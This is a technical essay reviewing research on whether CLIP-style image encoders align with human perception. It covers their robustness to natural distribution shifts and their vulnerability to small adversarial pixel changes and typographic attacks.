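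DreamSim scores 96.2% on NIGHTS but only 47.5% on THINGS. Its single-encoder versions score 49.6% on THINGS with OpenAI's CLIP, 47.9% with OpenCLIP and 44.3% with DINO, so the encoders that learned from text do better here. Croce and colleagues cite Fu and colleagues for the conclusion that tuning on NIGHTS worsens agreement on THINGS. Tuning on NIGHTS can also hurt performance on other tasks. In a test of detecting pornographic images by finding the most similar labelled example, it reduced the share of such images that CLIP ConvNeXt-B caught from 91.6% to 76.2%.

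A distance fitted to human judgements therefore depends on the question those people answered. A robustness set for the fox classifier needs the strengths of both kinds of encoder. It has to include pictures with a small shift or a slightly different pose, so it needs a good measure of how alike two pictures look. It also needs a good measure of what the pictures show, in order to exclude the cat painted over the fox.

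### Why the larger CLIP model scores lower

The largest CLIP model, ViT-L/14, has the lowest scores of all the encoders in the table, so agreement with people does not seem to come with scale. However, ViT-L/14 comes from OpenAI, whereas the smaller CLIP models come from OpenCLIP and learned from different images and text, so size is not the only difference. DreamSim's single-encoder versions offer a partial check, because two of them are CLIP models of the same size, ViT-B/32, one from OpenAI and one from OpenCLIP. After the same tuning, OpenAI's scored 1.5 points lower on NIGHTS and about three points lower on BAPPS. Some of ViT-L/14's deficit may therefore come from OpenAI's training rather than from size.

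Other evidence also suggests that better encoders don't automatically agree better with people. Zhang and colleagues found in 2018 that networks with better features for classification also tended to score better on 2AFC, with a correlation of 0.64. But *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites a 2022 study in which distances from more accurate classifiers could agree less with people on BAPPS. The three OpenCLIP models in the table are too few to settle the question, but they don't contradict the 2022 result. Their zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rises from 66.1% for ViT-B/32 to 70.1% for ViT-B/16 and 71.8% for ConvNeXt-B, while their BAPPS score falls slightly, from 69.1% to 68.2%. On NIGHTS, though, ConvNeXt-B is the best of the three.

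One plausible reason is that a good classifier has to ignore many things that people can see. Blurring the fox slightly or moving it a few pixels to the left doesn't change its label, so training for labels or captions encourages an encoder to discard this information. BAPPS tests sensitivity to these details. An encoder that ignores them may still be useful for a robustness set, which should contain the blurred fox anyway, so a low score on BAPPS is less damaging than it looks. However, the explicit form of the proposal can't depend on agreement with human judgement improving steadily as CLIP-style models grow.

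### Contrast, masking and constancy

Vision scientists have long used simple patterns to measure the faintest differences people can see. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the same kinds of pattern to test 45 image encoders, including variants of CLIP, DINO and DINOv2. Most were *Gabor patches*, which are soft stripes that fade towards the edge of the patch. Their *contrast* is the strength of the stripes against the background, and their *spatial frequency* is the number of stripes per degree of the visual field.

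Six of the nine tests concern detection, the ability to tell a faint pattern from a plain background. They vary the pattern's spatial frequency (for grey, red-green and yellow-violet stripes and for grey noise), the brightness of the background, and the size of the patch. Two tests concern *masking*, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. The last concerns *contrast constancy*, the tendency of clearly visible stripes to look about equally strong to people whether they are broad or fine, so that an object keeps its appearance as it moves away.

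In each test, Cai and colleagues measured the difference between two images by the angle between the encoder's outputs F and F′, as a fraction of 180 degrees:

S = (1/π) · arccos( F · F′ / (‖F‖ ‖F′‖) )

The images had to enter the network as decimal numbers because rounding them to the usual 256 levels would often have changed them by more than the smallest contrast people can detect.

For the detection tests, the researchers took 20 points along the human threshold, for example at 20 spatial frequencies, and varied the contrast at each in ten steps from half the threshold to twice the threshold. If S matched human vision, a pattern at 1.5 times its threshold would get the same value at every frequency, and a pattern at a higher multiple would get a higher value. The rank correlation between the 200 multiples and the 200 values of S would then be 1. Unlike 2AFC, this tests whether a given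 distance means the same thing for different images, which is necessary for using a single ε.

No encoder matched human judgement closely when the frequency of grey stripes varied. CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B had a correlation of 0.47, the same as a baseline with no encoder, and the best encoder reached 0.59. Cai and colleagues also tested ColorVideoVDP, a formula that vision scientists designed around measurements of human sight. It scored only 0.55 on this test, so the measure may account for some of the difficulty, but it did much better than the encoders on other tests. When the brightness of the background varied, it reached 0.90, compared with 0.42 for the same CLIP model and 0.63 for the best encoder. Both people and encoders become less sensitive to contrast in dim light, but the encoders' sensitivity falls too fast. Cai and colleagues suggest that this is because the training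 photographs were mostly well exposed and contained little information in dark areas.

The models matched human judgement more closely on masking. In the fox photograph, a faint pattern that would stand out against smooth snow can disappear in the fur. An ℓ∞ ball doesn't account for this difference because it allows the same change everywhere. Cai and colleagues used the same correlation to test masking, with striped masks in one test and noise in the other. The best-aligned CLIP model, ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B, scored 0.88 with stripes and 0.96 with noise. A DINOv2 model scored 0.95 on both, while ColorVideoVDP scored 0.74 and 0.76. Their explanation is that ordinary photographs are full of patterns on top of other patterns but rarely contain a barely visible pattern on a uniform background.

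The constancy test measured the contrast at which stripes of one width were as far from plain grey, according to S, as reference stripes of another width, and compared these matches with those made by people. Only DINOv2 and CLIP roughly followed the human pattern. The best CLIP model still had an error of 0.35 on a logarithmic scale of contrast, compared with 0.27 for the baseline without an encoder. Only one DINOv2 model did better than that baseline, with an error of 0.26.

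Laidlaw and colleagues started from the ideal of a set containing every change too small for people to see. The boundary of that set is the threshold of visibility, where the encoders match people worst. The encoders match people better on differences well above the threshold, which would favour a larger set that also includes visible but harmless changes. Still, stripes on a grey field are unlike anything the encoders trained on, and an attacker who has to save an image in an ordinary file can't use the faintest stripes.

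The study also casts doubt on using one score to measure human-like perception. CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have identical scores on NIGHTS, but with striped masks their correlations are 0.88 and 0.52. DINO does better than DINOv2 on both 2AFC datasets but much worse on masking. Cai and colleagues found no clear link between alignment and model size. In a supplementary analysis of DINO, DINOv2 and CLIP, however, models that matched people better on masking and constancy tended to perform better at their main tasks, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.8.

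### Paintings that CLIP separates

CLIP's embedding can also depend on things people hardly notice. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) computed the two directions along which CLIP embeddings vary most in a mixed set of human-made and AI-generated paintings. The two groups largely separated along these directions, even though the calculation didn't use labels for who or what had made each picture. The separation remained after conversion to greyscale and reduction to 112 by 112 pixels, but mostly disappeared at 24 by 24 pixels.

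The separation alone doesn't prove that CLIP's distance is wrong. Asperti notes that the two groups lie fairly close together in the full embedding space, and that generators may leave subtle statistical traces that CLIP detects but people miss. His experiment with altering individual pictures is more troubling. He used CLIP's gradients to find changes that would push a generated painting along the main direction of variation, while limiting their size and penalising rough, noisy changes. In the four examples he reports, no colour value changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and he describes the altered pictures as almost indistinguishable from the originals.

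One of these paintings moved by 0.47 within the plane of the two directions, so its full embedding moved at least that far. For embeddings of length 1, the distance d is the length of the movement divided by √2, which gives at least 0.33. Asperti also measured the effect of removing all colour from an image. The average cosine similarity with the original was about 0.90, so d was about 0.32. Halving the resolution gave a similarity of 0.93, or a d of about 0.26. By CLIP's distance, then, a hard-to-see change of at most 11 levels moved this painting at least as far as removing the colour normally does. A set large enough to include that change would also include many greyscale versions, which may not be harmless for a classifier that distinguishes red foxes from grey ones.

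The evidence is narrow because Asperti judged the visibility of the changes himself, without testing other people, and tried only a few pictures, as the search takes a lot of computation. The other three examples moved by 0.21 to 0.43. He also used a version of ViT-L/14, the CLIP model that agrees least with people on both 2AFC datasets, so smaller models might do better.

### Which images the tests contain

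Asperti found his altered paintings by searching for changes that move CLIP's embedding. The 2AFC and odd-one-out datasets contain no images found this way. Zhang and colleagues drew their distortions at random or took them from existing software, NIGHTS consists of ordinary generated pictures, and THINGS of pictures of objects. Cai and colleagues took their stripes from experiments on people. Agreement with human judgement on such images is therefore equivalent to average-case robustness.

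The datasets also contain few of the cases that cause invariance errors, such as Tramèr and colleagues' replacement of a goldfinch with a pineapple. BAPPS patches are mostly too small to show such a replacement. The attributes NIGHTS covers don't include object category, and the pictures in THINGS usually differ in much more than category. A distance could do well on all three datasets and still be smaller between the goldfinch and the pineapple than between the goldfinch and a brighter goldfinch.

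Even on ordinary images, these distances don't always agree with human judgement. DreamSim, the best of them on NIGHTS, gives the wrong answer on about 80 of the 2,120 test triplets. An attacker can cause far more errors, and Croce and colleagues lowered its score to 0.5% by changing the reference image by at most 4/255.

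## CLIP-style training and natural changes in images

The best evidence for the implicit form of the proposal comes from natural changes, meaning those that don't involve altering an image to make a model fail. Researchers mostly use five test sets to study them. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. ObjectNet shows everyday objects from varied angles and against varied backgrounds, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassified.

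### Effective robustness

A model that classifies more sketches correctly isn't necessarily better at coping with the change from photographs to sketches, because models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on sketches too. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, correct for this with a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced, *effective robustness*. They take many networks trained on ImageNet, plot their accuracy on the shifted test set against their accuracy on ImageNet, and fit a line β through the points. The effective robustness of a new model f is

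ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is its accuracy on ImageNet and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted set.

Most ImageNet-trained networks lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy going from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, while the CLIP models of Radford and colleagues lose about 6. An ordinary network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet would therefore get about 64% on ImageNetV2. The best CLIP model, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would get about 70%, so ρ = 70 − 64 = 6 points. People do equally well on both sets, so a fully robust model with 76% on ImageNet would have a ρ of 12.

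The differences are larger on pictures that look less like photographs. Zimmerli and colleagues tested a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on 400 million web images and BEiTv2, a vision transformer they list as trained on ImageNet alone. On ordinary photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, BEiTv2 scored 96.8% and CLIP 92.3%. On ImageNet-R's renditions of those classes, their results imply accuracies of about 63% for BEiTv2 and 84% for CLIP.

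Accuracy under natural changes also rises with scale. In *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language Image Learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2023) fitted power laws to two families of CLIP models, OpenAI's and OpenCLIP's. Ten times as much training computation was associated with 26% less error on the five shifted sets in one family and 42% less in the other. Error on ImageNet itself also fell, by 22% and 31% respectively, so β already predicts part of the improvement.

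### Text or training images

CLIP differs from ordinary ImageNet networks in several ways. It learned from different images and many more of them, used text in both training and testing, and had a contrastive loss. Fang and colleagues tried to separate these possible causes.

To isolate the effect of text in training, the researchers needed captions for pictures that already had class labels. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, so they retrieved the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them to create ImageNet-Captions. They then trained a ResNet-50 image encoder on these photographs twice, once with the captions and CLIP's contrastive loss and once as an ordinary classifier with the labels. The network trained on captions was less accurate (31.5% on ImageNet, compared with 48.7%). On most of the shifted sets, though, both kinds of network followed roughly the same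 line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on the shifted set, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's models. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, which had learned from all 400 million image-text pairs, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

This test could have missed a benefit from the text, because the caption-trained network classified only 2.7% of the sketches and 10.9% of the renditions correctly. Fang and colleagues therefore ran the reverse test, removing nearly all the language from a dataset on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. The dataset, YFCC-15M, contains 14.8 million captioned images from Flickr. They kept the images and the architecture, a ViT-B/16, and first trained the network on the images alone, using SimCLR. They then labelled each picture whose caption contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, 11% of the total, and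 trained a classifier on those pictures. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP training on all the images and captions gave 37.9% and 19.9%, and the effective robustness was similar.

The other possible causes did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Earlier studies had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which rules out the number of images as the cause. Contrastive training on ImageNet without text gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues also tested more than a hundred wordings of the text prompts. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy so much that mixing in random guesses would have had the same effect.

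Random guesses have this effect because they are equally inaccurate on both test sets. If we replace the ordinary network's answers on about 59% of the pictures with guesses, its accuracy falls from 76% to about 31.5% on ImageNet and from 64% to about 26.5% on ImageNetV2. The caption-trained network has the same ImageNet accuracy as this altered network but scores 24.0% on ImageNetV2, so the guesses have added about 2.5 points of effective robustness without making the ordinary network better at recognising anything. Comparisons of effective robustness are only informative between models of similar accuracy.

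Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training images, and that text helps only indirectly, by letting researchers train on varied pictures without labelling them. They say the diversity of the images is what matters, but they replaced one whole dataset with another, so the experiments can't separate diversity from other differences between YFCC and ImageNet. The result also weakens one reason for optimism about CLIP, that it could learn which changes are harmless from how people write about pictures, because an encoder that hardly used the text was about as robust.

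OpenAI had suggested a different explanation in *CLIP*, its announcement of the model. In its view, ordinary models fit the peculiarities of the benchmark they train on, whereas CLIP never trains on the benchmark. When OpenAI fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven other test sets did not improve. Effective robustness must have fallen, because β predicts higher accuracy on those sets for a model with higher ImageNet accuracy.

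This can be only part of the explanation. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet lose some robustness but remain clearly more robust than networks trained on ImageNet from the start. It also reports that CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions are not robust, although they are used zero-shot, like OpenAI's.

### Whether the test pictures were new to CLIP

The training images could have made CLIP robust in two ways. A varied collection might teach a network general features that also work on unfamiliar pictures. Or it might contain enough sketches and paintings that the test sets are no longer unfamiliar. A model that developers trust without a robustness set needs the general features, because it will encounter changes that were rare or absent in its training data.

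Exact copies of test images in the training data explain little of CLIP's advantage. In the supplement to *Reproducible Scaling Laws*, Cherti and colleagues searched for such copies in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images with text. They found copies of about 1% of the images in most test sets, 3.80% in ImageNet-R and 5.15% in ImageNet-Sketch. Those copies could raise a model's accuracy on ImageNet-R by at most 3.8 points, and only if the model would otherwise have got every copied image wrong. The CLIP model that beat BEiTv2 by about 21 points learned from a different collection, which would have to contain more than five times as many copies to explain the lead.

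Pictures in a similar style are much harder to rule out. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, *Does CLIP's generalization performance mainly stem from high train-test similarity?* (2023) and *In search of forgotten domain generalization* (2024), as evidence that test sets defined by style overlap with LAION-400M. Overlap alone does not show how much CLIP relies on it. Zimmerli and colleagues found that, as the amount of training data grew, errors on ImageNet-R fell much more steeply than errors on blurred or noisy photographs. They suggest that large collections already contain artistic renditions. OpenAI gives a contrasting example where the training data contained few similar pictures. CLIP had learned to read text in images, but it recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, compared with 99.75% for people.

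### ImageNet-C and pictures from the web

Familiarity is also a problem for ImageNet-C, the standard test of artificial but undirected changes. It applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression to ImageNet's test photographs, each at five strengths. When Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in 2019, networks were typically trained on ImageNet's clean photographs, so a good score meant a network could handle kinds of images it hadn't been trained on. Web collections contain many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a model trained on them may do well on ImageNet-C because it has already seen similar images.

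Li and colleagues support this argument in three ways. They searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and easily found similar images, although this doesn't show how common such images are. They also measured distance from LAION using FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images in a network's feature space. The FID was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own test set, LAION-C. However, the features came from a CLIP model, so this measurement depends on the kind of learned distance whose reliability is in question. Finally, recent models score well on ImageNet-C and much worse on LAION-C. This is weak evidence that LAION-C's distortions are novel, because Li and colleagues chose distortions that models found hard.

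CLIP's training doesn't seem to have made it especially good at ImageNet-C either. Zimmerli and colleagues measured the *attack success rate*, the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong when the image is altered. The average rate on ImageNet-C was 25.1% for a ViT-B/16 trained with labels on 14 million images, and 33.3% for a CLIP model with the same image architecture trained on 2 billion images. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) likewise found that CLIP generally doesn't outperform standard models except under natural shifts.

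Training on text may even be a disadvantage here. Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026), in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, argue that training with captions makes CLIP retain less fine visual detail than DINOv2, so that CLIP matches corrupted pictures to the wrong text with high confidence. They studied models that adapt to unlabelled test pictures as they arrive. A CLIP model that adapted by making its own predictions more confident reached only 25.2% accuracy on the strongest corruptions in ImageNet-C, with a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.40. Averaging its predictions with those of a classifier built on DINOv2 reduced the calibration error to 0.21. This fits their explanation, but averaging two different models often reduces overconfidence anyway.

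### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

Li and colleagues built LAION-C to test models on changes that even a web-scale dataset is unlikely to contain. They devised six synthetic distortions, each at five strengths, and applied them to 273 ImageNet photographs in each of 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and chair. They tested 58 vision models on the distorted images, and two multimodal language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a subset of them.

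Nineteen people also completed 11,400 trials in total in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of 16 icons. A warm-up session used different distortions so that they would not practise on the ones being tested.

The table gives accuracies averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G is the vision transformer with the highest overall score. The CLIP model is OpenAI's ViT-L/14 after further training on ImageNet labels, so its results are not zero-shot.

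| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | CLIP ViT-L/14, tuned | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small photographs of matching colour replace the tiles of the picture | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 28.0% |
| Vertical lines: short coloured strokes replace the picture | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 49.8% | 18.8% |
| Glitched: regions and colour channels shift sideways | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 68.2% | 20.8% |
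| Luminance checkerboard: the brightness changes from cell to cell | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes: overlapping figures cover the picture | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 55.4% | 21.2% |
| Stickers: patches from other photographs cover the picture | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 22.4% | 7.0% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 57.8% | 19.9% |

GPT-4o scored 54.1% overall and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. Li and colleagues see this as a reversal, because only a few years earlier people were far better than any network at recognising distorted pictures. The "best person" in the last row combines several people's scores. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so the row uses the best score among about six people for each distortion.

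The models' lead comes from the last three distortions. Li and colleagues suggest that vision transformers benefit on the checkerboard because processing an image in patches lets them handle light and dark areas separately. For the stickers and shapes, the researchers suspect that the models use the background. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and some models still name it correctly from the few parts of the picture that remain visible.

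This skill would be useful in many applications, but it is poor evidence for a shared sense of what a picture shows. If stickers hide almost all of the fox, a model could still answer "fox" because of the surrounding snow. It would probably give the same answer if the stickers hid a cat.

### Accuracy without human-like errors

If models recognised distorted pictures in the way people do, they should also fail on the same pictures. Li and colleagues checked this with *error consistency*,

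κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of pictures on which the model and the person are both right or both wrong, and pₑ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Identical patterns of error give κ = 1, and unrelated ones give 0. Across the models, κ ranged from 0 to 0.4 according to the main text, or from 0.15 to 0.45 according to the appendix. Older networks had similar values in a 2021 study, so the large gains in accuracy since then have apparently not made models' errors more human-like.

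These values look lower than they should, because κ can't reach 1 when one side is much more accurate. EVA-G was right on 67.5% of the pictures and people on 47.0%, so pₑ = 0.675 × 0.470 + 0.325 × 0.530 = 0.49. Even if EVA-G had failed only on pictures that people also got wrong, the two would have agreed on 79.5% of pictures, and κ would have been 0.60. The study also couldn't measure how consistent people are with one another, because no two participants saw the same picture. The stickers and the checkerboard are better evidence that models use different cues, because the differences in accuracy there are too large to come from a shared method.

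Li and colleagues also trained one of the CLIP-based models, a ViT-H, on 336,000 other photographs with the same six distortions, to see how much information the distorted pictures still contained. Its average accuracy rose from about 57% to 88%, and its accuracy on the stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%. They don't recommend this as a route to general robustness, and they suspect that the tuned model relies on features people don't use. Still, training on hand-specified distortions raised average accuracy about 30 points above what large-scale training had achieved.

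### More data or larger models

Zimmerli and colleagues tried to measure how scale affects robustness. They tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used six categories of altered images: random changes of colour and brightness, two families of geometric masks, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, and objects cut out of photographs and placed on black or noisy backgrounds. For each model, they averaged the attack success rate over the six categories. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a fall of 13.4 percentage points in this average, about four times the 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in training data.

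The two effects are hard to separate because larger models usually learn from more data. In this sample, the correlation between data and model size was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both at once, they obtained

ASR = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

where ASR is the attack success rate in per cent. With model size held constant, ten times as much data is worth less than half a point. This agrees with Fang and colleagues, who found that the choice of images matters and their number does not. DINOv2-G, the most robust of the 36 models, had a success rate of 10.3% after learning from 142 million curated images. The best SigLIP models, which also learn from images with text, came close to this with about 155 times as many.

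CLIP models followed the trend for data less closely than the other models, and most were less robust than it predicts. Zimmerli and colleagues blame the quality of web images, presumably with some justification, but model size may explain part of the shortfall. The four ViT-L/14 models they compare in detail had success rates of 18.5% to 27.1%, all better than the trend predicts, though some only slightly. The weak results must therefore come mainly from smaller CLIP models, which learned from as much data as the larger ones.

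The comparison of the four ViT-L/14 models also helps show how training data affect robustness. One model was trained on DFN-2B, a web collection filtered for quality, and another on MetaCLIP's 400 million images. Random hue changes overturned 10.8% of the DFN-2B model's correct answers and 16.1% of the MetaCLIP model's. Under the most opaque circular mask, the DFN-2B model did worse, with 87.7% overturned compared with 83.0% for the MetaCLIP model. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the quality filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects. If they are right, the people who chose the filter unintentionally helped determine which changes the model would tolerate. Nobody wrote a robustness set for the model, but its tolerance still depended on human decisions, which are harder to inspect than a written rule.

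### What the masks leave untested

The check with six people confirmed that masked pictures keep their meaning, and it also lets us compare people with models. It used 25 photographs at each level of opacity and set no time limit. At the highest opacity, the people averaged 93.3%, a DINOv2-B model scored 86.5% and a CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 69.1%. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 26.2%, but after training on masks of a simpler shape it scored 87.2%, well above CLIP.

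Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that people consistently outperform all models, which seems to contradict the LAION-C results. The viewing conditions could explain this, since participants in LAION-C had only seconds to look at pictures whose objects were sometimes almost invisible. The claim about all models is also too strong, because the comparison included only five and omitted DINOv2-G. On the same mask with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, DINOv2-G lost 18.3% of its correct answers and DINOv2-B lost 60.2%.

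Nearly all of these results concern the average case, because nobody adjusted individual images in response to a model's outputs. Zimmerli and colleagues call their alterations black-box attacks because the method requires no access to the model, but they didn't search for the model's weaknesses when making them.

Even a very limited search makes an attack more successful. The main robustness tests used eleven settings of the geometric masks. Against CLIP ViT-H/14, trained on 5 billion images, the average success rate over the eleven was 42%, but an attacker who picked the most effective setting would overturn 87% of the model's correct answers. The six people still scored 93% on that setting, although they chose among only ten classes. For DINOv2-G, picking the most effective setting raises the rate from 10% to 27%. The attacker wouldn't need to try all eleven settings on the model, because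 the same one or two tended to work best on every model in a family. An attack that uses the model's gradients can search far more changes than these eleven, and can do so separately for each picture.

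## CLIP-style training and worst-case attacks

Attacks that use CLIP's gradients reduce its accuracy to almost zero. In *Diversifying Counterattacks*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's ViT-B/32 with ten small steps per image, inside the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 4/255. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.08% to 0.00%. Average accuracy over 16 datasets, including ImageNet and sets of flower photos, satellite images and microscope images of tissue, fell from 61.51% to 0.06%.

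Shrinking the ball hardly helps. At ε = 1/255, where each colour value may change by a single level, the average was 2.73%. The best result was 14.64%, on Caltech-101, a dataset of everyday objects, and the result on CIFAR-10 was 0.66%.

Random changes of the same size barely affect CLIP's average accuracy. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) added random noise as large as the attack's limit to unattacked images. Average accuracy across the 16 datasets was 61.61% with the noise and 61.51% without it, though accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about four points. An attack within 4/255 reduced the average to 0.09%. Average-case and worst-case robustness within the same ball therefore differ by more than 60 points.

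These results are strong evidence against the implicit form of the proposal. CLIP fails on the kind of robustness set that researchers test most often, at both half and one eighth of the usual radius for CIFAR-10. The training that made CLIP much better at recognising sketches and paintings did not usefully protect it against attacks within these sets.

### Larger and newer encoders

ViT-B/32 is one of the smallest CLIP models, so its failure doesn't show that larger ones would fail too. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on ImageNet at ε = 2/255, up to ViT-g/14, whose image encoder has roughly ten times as many parameters as ViT-B/32's. Only the models with adversarially trained image encoders withstood the image attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues had found that ten times as many parameters went with 13 points fewer overturned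 answers in the average case, but no such gain appears in the worst case.

There is less evidence about newer encoders. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models, including CLIP and SigLIP 2, a 2025 Google encoder trained on images and text with a different loss from CLIP's. SigLIP 2 did best on nearly all the tests. However, the tests used images with misleading writing and other difficult pictures, not attacks within a pixel bound, so the results don't show whether SigLIP 2 would withstand the attack that reduced CLIP's accuracy to zero.

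### How tiny changes add up

A linear model shows how a change of four levels can do so much damage when random noise of the same size does none. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 values in a photograph by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Let the total be the fox's lead over the coyote. An attacker lowers every value with a positive weight by ε and raises every value with a negative weight by ε, so that all the changes push the total the same way:

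worst case: ε · Σ|wᵢ| = (4/255) × 150,528 × 0.01 ≈ 23.6

If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the typical change in the total is

random signs: ε · √(Σwᵢ²) = (4/255) × √150,528 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06

The ratio between the two is the square root of the number of values, about 388. Doubling the photograph's width and height would double this ratio.

In the earlier example, the fox's score was 3 higher than the coyote's after CLIP had multiplied its similarities by 100. If the linear model gives the same gap, random noise would need about 49 times its typical effect to close it. An attacker could close it by changing about half of the values by one level each.

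CLIP is not linear, but over very small changes a linear approximation is often good enough to guide an attack. Xing and colleagues use one to analyse how attacks change CLIP's embeddings. The example does not explain why a trained network would end up with such weights. If foxes and coyotes differed by 40 levels at every value, and the classifier relied on that difference, an attacker limited to four levels could cancel only a tenth of it. The attack succeeds because the classifier relies on much smaller differences.

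### Predictive features that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argue that faint patterns in photographs do predict the labels, and that networks learn them because training rewards only accuracy.

Take a task with two classes, y = +1 for foxes and y = −1 for coyotes. A feature g turns an image into a number. It is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average:

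E[ y · g(x) ] > 0

It is *robustly useful* if it still agrees after the worst change in the robustness set S:

E[ min over δ ∈ S of y · g(x + δ) ] > 0

A *non-robust feature* is useful on unmodified inputs but not under the worst allowed change. For example, the linear score above is useful if it averages 3 in the right direction, but the worst change within 4/255 lowers that average to 3 − 23.6 = −20.6.

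To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 training images very slightly, so that an ordinary network classified each one as a different, randomly chosen class. They then labelled each image with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, with a dog labelled "cat" and a ship labelled "frog". A new network trained only on these images still classified about 63% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Only the alterations connected the images to their new labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in images of real cats and frogs.

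This account is a serious problem for the implicit form. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on S, and S is not in the photographs or their labels. If the shape of a fox's ears and a faint texture in its fur predict the label equally well, nothing in the data leads a network to use the shape over the texture. People would ignore the texture, but someone has to give the network that information, and a robustness set is one way to provide it.

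### Whether the account fits contrastive training

CLIP's loss seems just as likely to reward faint patterns. At each training step, CLIP has to pick out an image's own text from 32,768 candidates, and any pattern that helps match fox images to "fox" captions lowers the loss, whether or not people can see it. Richer text changes the prediction target without limiting which features the network can use.

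If CLIP does rely on non-robust features, removing them should lower its accuracy on ordinary images. Xing and colleagues report average accuracies on unattacked images that fit this prediction. CLIP scored 61.51%, and a copy further trained in the ordinary way on Tiny ImageNet, a small set of low-resolution photographs, scored 55.80%. A copy adversarially trained on the same photographs at 4/255 with the method TeCoA scored 35.57%. Forgetting during further training can explain about six of the 26 points this copy lost. The removal of non-robust features would explain the other 20, although adversarial training on such a narrow dataset may also make a network forget more.

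The main evidence against simply applying the non-robust features account to CLIP comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). The paper tested non-robust features found with ordinary classifiers under other kinds of training, including contrastive training on images alone. The features lost most of their usefulness, which suggests that they are shortcuts tied to one way of training more than general facts about pictures. CLIP's weaknesses may therefore differ from an ordinary classifier's, but this doesn't make CLIP safer, since its accuracy under attack is close to zero.

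Another experiment suggests that CLIP's problem extends beyond the boundaries between labels. In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) attacked ViT-B/32 without using labels, by moving each image's embedding as far as possible from where it started. At ε = 4/255, average accuracy on six datasets fell from about 61% to 10%. Accuracy doesn't measure how far the embeddings moved, and a small move can change a label. But an attack that ignores labels would cross a nearby boundary with a small move only by chance. The size of the drop therefore suggests that many embeddings moved a long way, which would be a problem for the explicit form too.

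### Written words and unusual scenes

Some of CLIP's failures come from its training on image–text pairs. If someone sticks a note reading "coyote" next to the fox, CLIP may answer "coyote". Researchers call this a *typographic attack*. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers reported that CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. Captions on the web often repeat the words visible in a picture, such as the title on a book cover or the name on a shop front, so learning to read helps CLIP match pictures with text.

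Jia and colleagues tested CLIP-style models on RTA-100, which has 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 categories with misleading labels attached, some printed and some handwritten. CLIP models adversarially trained against small pixel changes scored 31.6%, lower than ordinary CLIP, so this training evidently didn't make them ignore writing. SigLIP 2 scored higher than both, which Jia and colleagues tentatively attribute to more varied training data.

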